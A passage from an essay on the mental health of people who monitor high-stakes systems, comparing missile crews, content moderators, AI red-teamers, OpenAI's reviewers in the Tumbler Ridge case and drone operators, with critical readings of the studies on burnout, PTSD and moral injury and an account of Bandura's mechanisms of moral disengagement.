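Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the whole force, and the questions cover exhaustion and despair better than they cover Maslach's other two dimensions. But the findings gained some support in early 2014, when the Air Force investigated around ninety launch officers at a base in Montana over cheating on proficiency tests. Deborah Lee James, then Air Force secretary, said that a demand for perfect scores had created undue stress and fear. The Air Force has since changed its testing and added incentive pay, so the RAND figures do not describe today's crews, and newer public measurements are scarce.

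None of these officers had killed anyone with a missile, and the complaints that reached the press were about long hours, career prospects and punishment for small errors. Burnout fits them well. Moral distress fits far fewer, and even the famous case is doubtful. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. In Jameton's terms he was morally uncertain, because he was asking for the information he needed to judge an order. He would have been in moral distress if he had judged an order wrong and had no way to refuse it.

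Some nuclear power plant workers have lived through the disaster they were supposed to prevent. Two to three months after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Jun Shigemura and colleagues surveyed 1,495 employees of the wrecked Daiichi plant and the nearby Daini plant, which avoided a meltdown. At Daiichi, 47 percent scored high for general psychological distress, compared with 37 percent at Daini. In both groups, workers who had met with discrimination or slurs were more likely to be distressed. The survey did not measure moral injury, and many of the workers had lost homes or relatives to the tsunami. But the results suggest that public blame can hurt people who had little control over a failure, which fits the idea of a moral crumple zone.

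Most people who oversee AI will probably spend their time as missile crews do, monitoring systems that usually work as intended and filling in forms to document their monitoring. If so, burnout would be their most common problem. This is an inference from a small, old study of a different job.

### Content moderators

Content moderators' work is closer to AI oversight, since many of them check material that software has flagged. Researchers have also studied them with better instruments. Gauthier and colleagues ran two studies between June 2021 and August 2024.

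The 166 moderators in the international study reported in questionnaires that they spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. About two-thirds had handled content showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. In the previous two weeks, they had experienced an average of 13 unwanted memories of things they had seen at work. Forty-three (25.9 percent) reached the cut-off for probable PTSD, and 48.5 percent reached the one for depression. The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8 percent, which is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma, although at one point the text presents it as a share of the whole sample.

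The American study had 45 participants in the Seattle area. Nineteen were moderators, and 26 were data labellers or technical support workers who did not expect to see disturbing material. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and hours. Everyone filled in the questionnaires, and trained interviewers assessed them for psychiatric disorders, at the start and three months later.

On the questionnaire, five of the 19 moderators (26.3 percent) had probable PTSD. The rate was almost the same in the international sample, even though most of those moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, while more than half of the Americans earned at least $90,000. But only one of the 19 met the criteria for PTSD when interviewed, so the questionnaire result does not show that 26 percent of moderators have PTSD. The two results may differ partly because the questionnaire covers trauma from any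 period of life, while the interviewers asked specifically about trauma from moderation work.

The interviewers also rated how severe each person's symptoms were, on a scale from 0 to 80. Moderators averaged 5.61 and the comparison group 0.04. Gauthier and colleagues express the difference as an effect size, d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. With the standard deviations they report, 5.16 and 0.20, the sum comes out roughly as follows:

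d = (5.61 − 0.04) / 3.65 ≈ 1.5

Researchers conventionally call a d above 0.8 large. Here, d is large mainly because scores in the comparison group hardly varied. The moderators' average is very low in absolute terms, and no moderator scored above 16.

The method also produced some of that contrast. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one, through their work, but only one of the 26 comparison workers did, and that person scored 1. The comparison group's average of 0.04 is what results if the other 25 were given zeros without being rated. The figure of 1.50 therefore partly reflects that moderators, unlike support staff, see traumatic material at work.

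Other differences between the groups are clearer but are based on few people. Three moderators and none of the comparison workers had a current mood disorder. Eleven moderators (58 percent) and seven comparison workers (27 percent) had experienced major depression at some point, though some of those episodes may have come before the job. More of the comparison workers reported hazardous alcohol use (38.5 percent, against 10.5 percent of the moderators). By the three-month follow-up, the groups no longer differed in depression.

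#### Workplace culture

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the organisation of the work matters as well as exposure. They scored workplace culture by asking participants how far they agreed with 13 statements, such as "Wellness is part of my company's culture". In both samples, people who gave their workplace lower scores tended to be more depressed. The link was weak in the international sample (a standardised coefficient of −0.16) and moderate in the American sample (−0.32), which included the comparison group. The culture score was not significantly related to PTSD in either sample, and no workplace measure predicted PTSD or depression three months later.

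Hours of exposure did not predict symptoms either, but almost everyone in the study had a similar amount of exposure. Employers appear to cap it, and most participants spent about four hours a day or less on disturbing content, so the study can't show the effects of much heavier exposure. Earlier surveys by Ruth Spence and colleagues, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, did find more distress among moderators with more exposure.

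The strongest predictor was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". Such thoughts are close to being symptoms of depression themselves, so this finding is less informative than it looks. International moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse PTSD and depression scores. This is more useful for understanding operators, because drone crews and analysts are often not allowed to tell anyone about their work. However, the link may also exist because moderators who feel worse talk less.

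The study does not show that moderation causes mental health problems, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody assessed the participants before they took the job, so people with a history of depression may have been more likely to become moderators. All the participants were still employed, so the study left out those who had quit because they could not bear the work. People who are depressed may also judge their employer more harshly, so the link with workplace culture could run in the other direction. Microsoft funded the project but, according to the researchers, had no part in the design or analysis.

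The comparison with Nina is also difficult because the researchers did not measure burnout, moral distress or moral injury. A moderator who scores high for depression might be tired of quotas, angry about a policy that forces her to leave a cruel video online, or ashamed of a threat she missed, and the questionnaires do not distinguish between these.

### AI red-teamers

Red-teamers test AI models by trying to make them misbehave before the public does. A tester may have to pose as a child abuser or a terrorist and invent requests such a person might make. She keeps going until the model produces something vile, then documents it and starts again.

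In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call AI red-teaming "interactional labor" and argue that it carries risks that content moderation does not, because red-teamers help to create the material rather than only finding it. They support the argument by analogy. American veterans who had killed had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for the violence they had seen. Slaughterhouse workers report intrusive thoughts and depression. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated woman showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real.

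The analogies are limited. Veterans and slaughterhouse workers have killed living beings, whereas a red-teamer has no victim and is trying to protect people. The virtual-reality experiment is a closer match, but it shows stress during a session and gives little evidence of whether harm lasts.

Direct evidence comes mostly from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming, and most of them also did other content work. One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn the bloggers' language and bringing it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people who were better at red-teaming a model could feel worse about themselves for what it produced.

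Another tester preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because it let them think, "I didn't come up with this." The remark fits the American veterans' survey, where moral injury was more often linked to people's own acts than to acts they had witnessed. Working from prepared prompts may also be a simple way to protect testers, though nobody seems to have tested whether it makes a lasting difference.

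Zhang and colleagues call what some interviewees described "moral injury", but they did not use a moral injury scale. Their survey asked about sleep, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and on average the 67 participants rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Red-teamers had much less exposure than the others, with a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the full sample worked with content for 30 to 40 hours.

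Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, acknowledge that there is "little empirical research" on the psychological effects of the work. They warn of guilt and of a "loss of self" like that seen in some undercover police officers. For moral injury in red-teamers, both they and Pendse and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues. Jina Suh of Microsoft is an author of all three papers. The claim depends largely on the same handful of interviews in each, so the papers are not three independent confirmations of it. Pendse and colleagues also mention some contrary evidence, that testers in an early Anthropic project felt positive about their tasks.

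It is reasonable to believe that some red-teamers are badly affected, but nobody knows how many. Their work differs from oversight because they produce harmful text on purpose in a test, while an overseer has to decide what to do about something that may hurt real people.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a decision of that sort in June 2025. Automated systems had flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young Canadian, for conversations about gun violence, and the company sent the account to human reviewers. OpenAI closed it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI says it learned only afterwards that she had opened a second account.

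The Wall Street Journal first reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the story, the group itself decided against it, but The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, attributes the decision to management. The employees may well have been in moral distress in Jameton's sense if their managers refused, but not if they made the decision themselves.

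According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), people suing OpenAI allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Complaints filed in September also allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), two reviewers allegedly wanted to contact the police.

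OpenAI describes the decision differently. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had considered whether the account warranted a referral and "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told NPR that neither Lehane nor public relations played any part in the decision. His quoted remarks do not settle whether any investigator recommended a referral. According to Infobae, the company's lawyers have since argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

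No court has yet ruled on these competing accounts. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the parties to publicly file largely unredacted versions of the complaints on 8 December. Established outlets support the claim that staff debated calling the police, but the claim that superiors overruled them is still an allegation, which OpenAI partly disputes.

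If the allegation is true, the reviewers' position in June 2025 was close to Nina's when her commander ignored the bicycles. They had reached a judgement, and someone with more authority prevented them from acting on it. A colleague who could not decide what the messages meant was in moral uncertainty, while one who argued against a referral, sure that the threshold was not met, had no conflict at the time. Eight months later, the news from Tumbler Ridge could have become a potentially morally injurious event for all of them, including the colleague who had been sure. How any of them felt is unknown, because the lawsuits concern what they recommended.

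The shooting does not prove that the reviewers who wanted to call the police were right, because they and their superiors had to decide without knowing what would happen. A company with hundreds of millions of users will see many violent fantasies that lead to nothing, and a needless police visit can do harm, particularly to a teenager with mental health problems. But OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that a user need not discuss a target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new rules, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised for the failure to alert the police. The statement and the apology both suggest that the old threshold was too high, regardless of who applied it.

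Clearer rules and more authority for reviewers might prevent some moral distress, but they would not make the decision any easier to bear. Kwon said his staff come to work knowing they may face "a decision that they'll think about for the rest of their lives". A reviewer who can call the police on her own authority does not have to watch a manager ignore her advice, but if she decides not to call and someone dies, she will have fewer people to share the blame with.

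## Distance: what drone crews experience

The OpenAI reviewers read messages and learned of the deaths eight months later. Drone crews watch the person they may kill, then the explosion, then the body. "Distance" can mean at least four things when we say that they kill "at a distance".

Physical distance is how far the operator is from the target. Visual distance is how little of the target she can see. Emotional distance is how little she feels about what happens to him. Moral distance is the extent to which she treats his death as needing no justification by her own standards.

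On one mission over Afghanistan, a drone crew was physically far from a small child but close in the other three senses. The crew sat 4,500 kilometres from their target, and their aircraft flew 4,500 metres above him. They had already held fire four times because civilians were near him. On the fifth attempt a supervisor ordered them to shoot, but the sensor operator saw the child on the back of the man's bicycle and stopped the pilot. The man reached his hideout and lifted the child into his arms, and the crew were relieved. Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force (RAF) chaplain who now teaches ethics at the University of Portsmouth, heard about the mission while interviewing British drone operators and 25 of their wives and partners. Gazeta's *Operador de drone militar sofre tanto quanto quem mata de perto*, a Brazilian newspaper article, retells the story.

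Emotional distance can also differ from moral distance. An operator may feel sick after a strike she considers right, or stay calm after one she later decides was wrong. Moral injury depends on her judgement of the strike, so her emotional reaction at the controls neither proves it nor rules it out.

Nor does physical distance always bring safety, as a comparison of three kinds of crew shows.

| Crew | Distance from the target | What they see | Danger to themselves |
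| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second World War bomber crew | A few kilometres, mostly straight down | Streets, fires and smoke | Very high |
| Reaper crew in Nevada | Thousands of kilometres | People, sometimes for days, and their bodies afterwards | Almost none |
| Ukrainian crew near the front | From about one kilometre to many | Soldiers close up, usually for a short time | High |

### Does the screen numb the killer?

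Critics of drones have often claimed that killing by remote control becomes too easy. In 2010 Philip Alston, then a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, warned of a "playstation mentality". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most people strongly resist killing someone they perceive as a human being.
2. The resistance weakens as the distance to the victim grows.
3. Drone crews are farther from their victims than any other soldiers, and see them only as figures on a screen.
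4. So drone crews kill with little resistance and feel little afterwards.

Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, made the best-known case for the first two premises in his book *On Killing*. He described a scale from killing by hand, the hardest, to high-altitude bombing. Bomber crews in the Second World War knew what their bombs did to the people below, but distance let them deny it emotionally. The philosopher Jai Galliott later added "drone range" at the far end of the scale, where he expected killing to be easiest. Historians have questioned some of the evidence for a deep resistance to killing, but the rival argument also relies on that premise, so the doubt does not favour either side.

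The rival argument is that long watching makes the killing intimate. Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, defends a version of it:

1. Most people strongly resist killing someone they perceive as a human being.
2. Distance weakens the resistance only when it hides the victim.
3. A drone's camera shows the victim in detail, sometimes for days beforehand, and also shows what the missile does to him.
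4. So drone crews keep much of their resistance, and killing may violate what they believe.

The dispute is mainly about the second premise. Bomber crews cannot settle it because they were both far from their victims and unable to see them. Snipers are a better test because a telescopic sight gives them a much closer view of victims who are still physically far away. Enemark cites a First World War memoir in which a sniper describes quitting out of guilt because the sight made his victims seem close enough to shake hands with. This is the reaction the intimacy argument predicts, though a single case is weak evidence.

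Seth Norrholm, a psychiatry researcher at Wayne State University, says in Military Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) that crews may follow someone for weeks or months, see him eat with his family and play football, and then be ordered to kill him the next day. Brandon Bryant, a former US Air Force sensor operator whom Enemark quotes, said that after his first strike he watched on infrared as a man who had lost a leg bled onto the ground until his body was the same colour as the earth around it.

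A crew that sees a person clearly may still not sympathize with him. Over a month of watching a man, they may see him kiss his children, or they may see him bury bombs beside a road, which could make the strike easier to justify. Long surveillance can also convince them that they have the right man. Much of the testimony comes from a few people who chose to speak publicly, and they may be the ones the work hurt most.

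The arguments may also apply to different missions. When ground troops call for help, a crew often has little time to watch the enemy before firing. Before a targeted killing, which is the deliberate killing of a chosen individual away from a battle, the crew may watch that person for days. Enemark expects moral injury to be more likely after targeted killings. A survey can test this prediction only if it separates the two kinds of mission.

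### Killing without risk

Enemark also argues that drone operators can suffer moral injury because they kill without risking their own lives. Societies forbid killing but make an exception for soldiers, traditionally in part because soldiers on each side accept the risk of being killed. A drone operator in Nevada accepts no such risk, so she may feel that the exception does not cover her, even if the strike was lawful and hit the right person. She can be injured by concluding that she took part in a slaughter rather than a fight.

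This claim is about what an operator may feel, not whether the strike was permissible. Enemark supports it with cases in which soldiers disliked killing people who could not fight back. In 1991 American pilots attacked Iraqi forces retreating from Kuwait, and some later expressed misgivings. Bryant recalled following five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan. The crew waited until the men were asleep, then killed them, and Bryant called his part in it "cowardly murder".

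Enemark does not try to measure how many operators feel this way. By contrast, IMEG, a group of medical experts that advises the British government on armed forces compensation, lists the absence of physical risk to operators among the obvious advantages of armed drones.

Enemark accepts that operators can more easily justify strikes that protect ground troops, because these strikes save people in immediate danger. This poses a difficulty in his treatment of such missions, since the operator is just as safe during them as during a targeted killing. If saving others is enough to make her feel justified, a targeted killing may be harder to justify because there is no urgent threat, and her own safety may matter much less. Similarly, few people would expect someone who shoots a hostage-taker from a safe rooftop to feel like a murderer just because he was not in danger.

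Some operators see their own safety as an advantage. A former British drone pilot quoted in the Vietnamese news report *Vết thương vô hình sau những trận chiến UAV* (Báo Mới) said that the absence of risk balanced the long hours and the killing, and that the most dangerous part of his day was the drive to work.

Other people worry about that drive. Soldiers deployed abroad stay among comrades in a place where killing is part of the job, while a crew member in Nevada may take part in a strike in the afternoon and help with homework in the evening. Enemark argues that the daily return to a peaceful life keeps reminding operators that killing is normally wrong. Norrholm told Military Times that the armed forces have tried to separate work from home more clearly, to prevent what people call "psychological whiplash". The long-term effects of this whiplash are unclear. Family life could also protect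 some operators, because they don't spend months away from the people they love.

### Surveys and medical records

Newspapers described drone pilots as traumatised before researchers had much data. *Dwie hipotezy na temat psychiki pilotów dronów na wojnie*, a sceptical article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, traces the idea to a 2008 Associated Press story. The story's headline was about operators who suffered like their comrades on the battlefield, but the reporter wrote that none of those interviewed had expressed any particular concern about their missions.

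Psychologists at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, including Wayne Chappelle, conducted the first large surveys of drone crews. In 2011 they reported that 29 percent of the crew members surveyed were burned out. The Air Force was expanding its drone fleet quickly at the time and did not have enough crews, so the figure is a better guide to burnout in that period than to burnout today.

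Chappelle and his colleagues then surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators about PTSD. In 2014 they reported that 4.3 percent, or about 47 people, had symptoms severe enough to fit the diagnosis. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) compares this with 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from deployment, and with less than 1 percent in drone operators' medical records. The survey rate may be higher than the rate in the records because operators admit on a questionnaire to symptoms they would hide from a military doctor, who can stop them from flying. But a questionnaire also usually counts some people whom a clinician would not diagnose, as happened with the Seattle moderators.

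Clinical interviews help here, but the samples are small. For *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, researchers gave questionnaires and diagnostic interviews to 85 pilots and sensor operators from two US Air Force squadrons. They found no current case of PTSD caused by remote warfare. Zero cases in a sample of this size do not mean that the true rate is zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval at three divided by the number of people:

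3 / 85 ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percent.

So the interviews are consistent with a rate only slightly below the survey's 4.3 percent. The more informative result is that none of the operators who reported higher distress named remote warfare as a significant cause.

Medical records also show no obvious epidemic of mental health problems. Enemark cites a study of Air Force diagnoses from 2003 to 2011, which found that drone pilots had mental health problems about as often as pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Both groups had lower rates than people in other Air Force jobs. Kieffer and Stahlman's *Mental Health Disorders, Behavioral Health Problems, Fatigue and Sleep Outcomes* later covered the years up to June 2019 and included sensor operators and other crew. It also covered fatigue and sleep disorders, which a count of psychiatric diagnoses would miss.

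Australian drone operators who served in the Middle East between 2001 and 2014 were slightly less likely than other Australians deployed there to report high distress or PTSD symptoms, both when they came home and six months later. But Australia's drones there were unarmed, and the operators had deployed with everyone else, so the comparison is little evidence about crews who fire missiles and go home after their shifts.

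Figures for British operators conflict. Báo Mới, a Vietnamese source citing the Telegraph, reports that a 2019 study at King's College London found psychological symptoms that significantly reduced the ability to work in 70 percent of British operators, while another study found PTSD-related symptoms in 30 percent. The 70 percent figure is hard to believe as reported. IMEG describes two squadrons that together provided surveillance and strikes around the clock all year, which they could hardly have done if seven in ten members were seriously impaired. The wording may have changed between the study and the newspapers, or the researchers may have counted mild problems.

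### The Army study

The largest study, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), covers the US Army, whose drones mostly fly lower and closer to ground troops than the Air Force's. It used records on all 678,548 enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014, of whom 2,856 worked as drone operators at some point. It compared how often operators and other soldiers took a PTSD questionnaire, how high they scored on it, and how often they received a new diagnosis.

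Nelson and his co-authors found that 93 of the operators (3.26 percent) had a PTSD diagnosis, compared with 6.87 percent of the other soldiers, a ratio of 0.47. But operators were younger on average, had served for less time and had much higher aptitude scores, all of which were associated with fewer diagnoses. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, including how recently each soldier had been in combat, the ratio rose to 0.66 (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.80). At any given time, an operator without a diagnosis was 34 percent less likely to receive one than a comparable soldier.

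Operators were also 35 percent less likely to take the questionnaire. They may have been healthier, because doctors mostly seem to have used the questionnaire with soldiers who already had symptoms. Or they may have hidden their symptoms to keep working, a possibility that Nelson and colleagues raise.

Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of operators and 10 percent of other soldiers have PTSD. If doctors detect 60 percent of the cases among other soldiers but only 40 percent among operators, the records will show PTSD in 6 percent of other soldiers and 4 percent of operators. The ratio is then 0.67, almost exactly the same as in the study, even though PTSD is equally common in both groups.

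Nelson and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adjusting for whether each soldier had taken the questionnaire and how they had scored, so less frequent testing alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the adjustment cannot correct for operators who gave false answers on the questionnaire or to a doctor. Only 178 operators took the questionnaire. After adjustment, their average score was 1.26 points lower than other soldiers' on a scale from 17 to 85, a difference that could be due to chance.

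The study gives good reason to doubt that Army drone operators have an unusually high rate of PTSD. It cannot show how killing by drone affects people, because Nelson and colleagues grouped crews who could fire missiles with crews who only watched. They did not measure burnout or moral injury, and they followed soldiers for only about two and a half years on average, all while the soldiers were still in the Army.

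Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) misreport the study in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*. They attribute to Nelson a PTSD rate of 8.2 percent within 24 months, which does not appear in the paper. They also cite the paper for the claim that crews who carry out strikes suffer more moral distress and burnout than crews who only do surveillance, but Nelson and colleagues never made that comparison. The review correctly says that the Army study found less PTSD than researchers usually find in combat troops. Still, a reader who relied on the review would think the Army data showed that strike crews are at special risk.

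Xue and colleagues suggest that drone operators often cannot qualify for a PTSD diagnosis because their own lives are not in danger. However, DSM-5 counts exposure to traumatic events through a screen when it is part of a person's work.

### Workload or killing?

Exhaustion is the most consistent finding. According to Báo Mới's summary, a 2026 review in *BMJ Military Health* combined 14 studies of drone personnel from Britain, the United States, Australia, Italy and Israel. Between 25 and 37 percent had high emotional exhaustion, and 13 to 16 percent had psychological distress. In the two studies that covered suicidal thoughts, 4.4 to 8 percent reported them. The 2011 figure of 29 percent falls within the range for exhaustion, though exhaustion is only one of the three parts of burnout.

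The reviewers name long hours, a shortage of experienced staff, unpredictable shifts and broken sleep as the main causes of poor mental health, and none of these depends on killing anyone. In the early Air Force surveys, crews also complained mostly about their working conditions. The same rota would probably exhaust staff in a hospital or an air traffic control centre too.

But the reviewers also think part of the emotional burden comes from watching violence, making high-stakes decisions and being responsible for the results. The two explanations are hard to separate because crews in squadrons that fly more missions usually work longer hours and watch more deaths. A researcher would need to compare armed drone crews with people who share only some parts of the job.

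| Comparison group | Shared with armed drone crews | Different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crews of unarmed surveillance drones | Shifts, screens and much of what they see | They do not release weapons |
| Crews of manned strike aircraft | Killing from the air | Less watching, more danger, long periods away from home |
| Shift workers in non-combat military jobs | Hours and broken sleep | No killing and no violent images |

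If armed crews were no worse off than surveillance crews, firing weapons would probably matter less than the shifts and the images. If surveillance crews were also no worse off than other shift workers, the images would not matter much either.

Norrholm's 2023 literature review, which covers part of the second row, found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in crews of manned aircraft, according to Military Times. The Air Force records show similar rates of diagnosis in the two groups. Both findings can be right, because people can have symptoms for years without a diagnosis. Neither shows that killing explains any difference between the groups, since manned crews kill too.

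Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) studied moral injury more directly in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, presented at a military health conference in August. They surveyed about 370 drone personnel on how often they had experienced 16 kinds of violent event through their work. They grouped the events by whether they involved enemy forces, friendly forces, non-combatants, weapons, violent acts or a feeling of responsibility. Then they tested how each kind of event, and support from colleagues or leaders, related to scores on the Moral Injury Events Scale.

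Events that involved non-combatants or for which people felt responsible were especially strongly linked to those scores. Exposure to violent events mattered about twice as much as support did. Support from leaders was mainly related to feelings of betrayal. If the pattern is right, crews experience killing a bystander very differently from killing an armed enemy, even when the missile, the screen and the distance are the same.

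The result is weaker than it looks, because the Moral Injury Events Scale mainly measures exposure rather than injury. The strongest links were with scores for witnessing wrongdoing, and someone who has watched a missile kill civilians will naturally report having witnessed something wrong, so the links do not show that she had lasting guilt or shame.

Another problem is that Colon Rivera and colleagues ran 128 analyses, combining 16 events, two sources of support and four outcomes. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about six would look significant by chance. When they tested whether support reduced the effect of violent events, they got two to three times as many significant results as chance would produce, so chance could account for between a third and a half of those results. They also surveyed people who were still serving and, as they point out, those who had seen the worst may already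 have left.

Congress has ordered a study that could fill some of these gaps. According to Military Times, the defence budget law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to measure PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury in drone pilots and in the people who analyse combat imagery or assess targets. The Pentagon must compare these groups with aircrew who fly conventional combat missions and with troops deployed in non-combat flying roles, and must also examine shift work, sleep, isolation and exposure to civilian deaths. The report is due to the House and Senate armed services committees by December 2026.

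Including the analysts is particularly useful because many of them watch the same deaths as the crews but don't fire. But comparing the two groups will help only if the Pentagon reports their results separately and uses a scale that measures moral injury as well as exposure.

### Ukrainian crews

The war in Ukraine is a different test, because many Ukrainian drone crews are in danger themselves. Some fly small drones that drop grenades. Others steer exploding "first-person view" drones into their targets, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's nose.

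Ward interviewed three Ukrainian servicewomen for the British radio station LBC (*‘In war you can’t start over’*). These women are physically far from many of their targets but still in danger from them. Kateryna Avdieieva, a reconnaissance operator, had sometimes worked about a kilometre from Russian lines, and the crew that relieved hers at one position ended up in a firefight with enemy infantry. Daryna, who flies drones that intercept other drones, said that pilots often work alongside the infantry.

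If Enemark is right about danger, such crews should find it easier than Reaper crews to feel entitled to kill. The Kyiv Independent's *'You try not to look at the face'*, based on interviews with six former drone pilots in 2026, offers some support. One of them, Dmytro Havinskyi, said that he and the Russian were both soldiers and that the Russian wanted to kill him.

Havinskyi described a case that still bothers him. In 2023, near Bakhmut, he was ordered to kill a Russian who already had a serious leg wound and was crawling for cover. He dropped a second grenade. He thinks finishing off the wounded is wrong, and suspects he was making excuses when he told himself the man would have bled to death anyway. The danger of the war did not resolve his doubts, perhaps because this man no longer seemed dangerous. It doesn't settle the legal question either. Nadia Volkova, who directs a Ukrainian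 legal organisation, told the newspaper that the law protects wounded soldiers who are out of the fight, whether or not the attacker uses a drone.

But the Ukrainian pilots who do feel justified may feel that way because they are defending their country against an invasion, which several of them cited, rather than because they are in danger themselves. A fair test of Enemark's argument would need crews who fight a defensive war from complete safety, or crews who risk their lives in a war they consider pointless.

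The interviews partly support both the numbing and the intimacy arguments. Havinskyi, who had also served in the infantry, said that the video feed works like a filter and makes a death less haunting. Serhii, a 26-year-old former pilot, said the screen had spared him the smell of corpses and the screams of the dying. A camera lets operators see victims up close without hearing or smelling them, a difference that gets too little attention in both arguments.

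Havinskyi had a rule never to look at a Russian soldier's face before killing him, because the face might stay with him for the rest of his life. He would not have needed this rule if the screen made victims seem unreal. He was deliberately increasing the visual distance, as one would expect if seeing victims clearly makes killing harder.

Mariia, 28, compared a kill to scoring a point in a video game and called it a joy. She also said that the excitement protected her psychologically, and spoke of hating Russian soldiers for invading her country, so the comparison is weaker evidence for Alston's worry than it sounds on its own. Yehor, a former company commander, said that he no longer saw Russians as human. In 2022 he had treated the wounds of a surrendering Russian, but his attitude changed later in the war, in which his best friend died beside him. His emotional distance from the enemy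 seems to have come at least partly from his physical closeness to the fighting. A pilot in Nevada who had lost nobody might find it harder to hate the enemy soldiers he sees on a screen.

Lee told the Kyiv Independent that reactions probably depend on how empathetic a pilot is, and that trauma can appear years later. He argues from his British interviews that drone crews suffer as much as soldiers who fight up close. Many of the people he interviewed felt strong emotions, but he did not compare them systematically with other soldiers, so the interviews cannot establish that the suffering is equal. Most research on drone crews could miss trauma that appears years later, because the people studied were still in uniform.

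Six pilots cannot represent Ukraine's drone force, and soldiers talking to their own country's press during an invasion may not want to admit regret. *Sindromul „cerului sfâșiat”*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites a reserve officer, Valentin Kovalski, who writes that nobody has yet published a representative study of mental health among Ukrainian first-person-view drone crews. Without one, it is hard to know how to interpret a pilot like Serhii, who says that he has never struggled psychologically with the killing. He estimates that he has killed about 130 people, and he sometimes thinks about the village where he was born, which has three or four hundred inhabitants and could not replace 130 people in ten years.

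## Acting under orders: moral disengagement and betrayal

Serhii may be untroubled because he believes that killing invaders is right. Or he may have found ways to stop applying his own moral standards to the killing. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, called this moral disengagement. An outsider can't easily tell which is true, and Serhii may not know either. Acting under orders makes disengagement easier, because someone else has made the decision and supplied the reasons for it.

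### Eight ways to avoid self-blame

In Bandura's theory, most people refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. But Bandura (2002) explains in *Selective Moral Disengagement* that people can prevent this self-condemnation by changing how they see the act, their own part in it, its results or its victim. He lists eight mechanisms for doing this, and applies them to prison staff in *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*.

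People who use moral justification see the killing as serving a worthy purpose. One member of an execution team said he would stop if the work went against his morals or the Bible. A drone crew may think of the soldiers a strike will save. Bandura considers this mechanism especially influential because it both removes guilt and makes people want to do the job well.

Euphemism replaces plain words for killing with milder ones. Prisons call execution "capital punishment", and American drone crews call the command that requests a strike "the customer", according to Philipps (2025), in *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a ‘Moral Injury’ Risk, Experts Say*. Advantageous comparison compares the act with something worse. Lethal injection looks merciful next to the murder the prisoner committed, and one missile looks restrained next to the bombing of a city.

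In displacement, people pass responsibility up to whoever gave the order or made the law. One guard told the researchers that it was not up to him "to say yea or nay", because judges and juries decide. In diffusion, people spread responsibility among colleagues. When an execution team straps a prisoner down, one officer fastens the left leg, another the right leg, and others the arms, torso and head. A guard at San Quentin in California, who had strapped down prisoners' legs in 126 executions, said he had never pulled the trigger and wasn't the executioner. Armed forces split up the killing in a Reaper strike in a similar way, although mainly because the tasks need different skills.

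People can also ignore or play down the consequences, for example by telling themselves that a prisoner feels nothing. Drone crews find this harder than most operators because they keep watching after a strike to count the dead. A content moderator who never learns whether a threat was real knows of fewer consequences to ignore.

The last two mechanisms concern the victim. Execution staff described condemned prisoners as less than human, and Yehor, the Ukrainian company commander, described Russian soldiers the same way. Staff also blamed the prisoners for their own deaths. A drone crew might likewise reason that a passenger they killed should not have been riding with an insurgent.

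The mechanisms on this list are hard to identify because an excuse can sound exactly like a good reason. A pilot who says her strike saved a convoy may be using moral justification to quiet her conscience, or she may be giving a good reason that is true. She is morally disengaged only if she is not applying her own standards to the act. One sign of this would be that she rejects the same reason when an enemy pilot gives it.

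### Execution staff in three states

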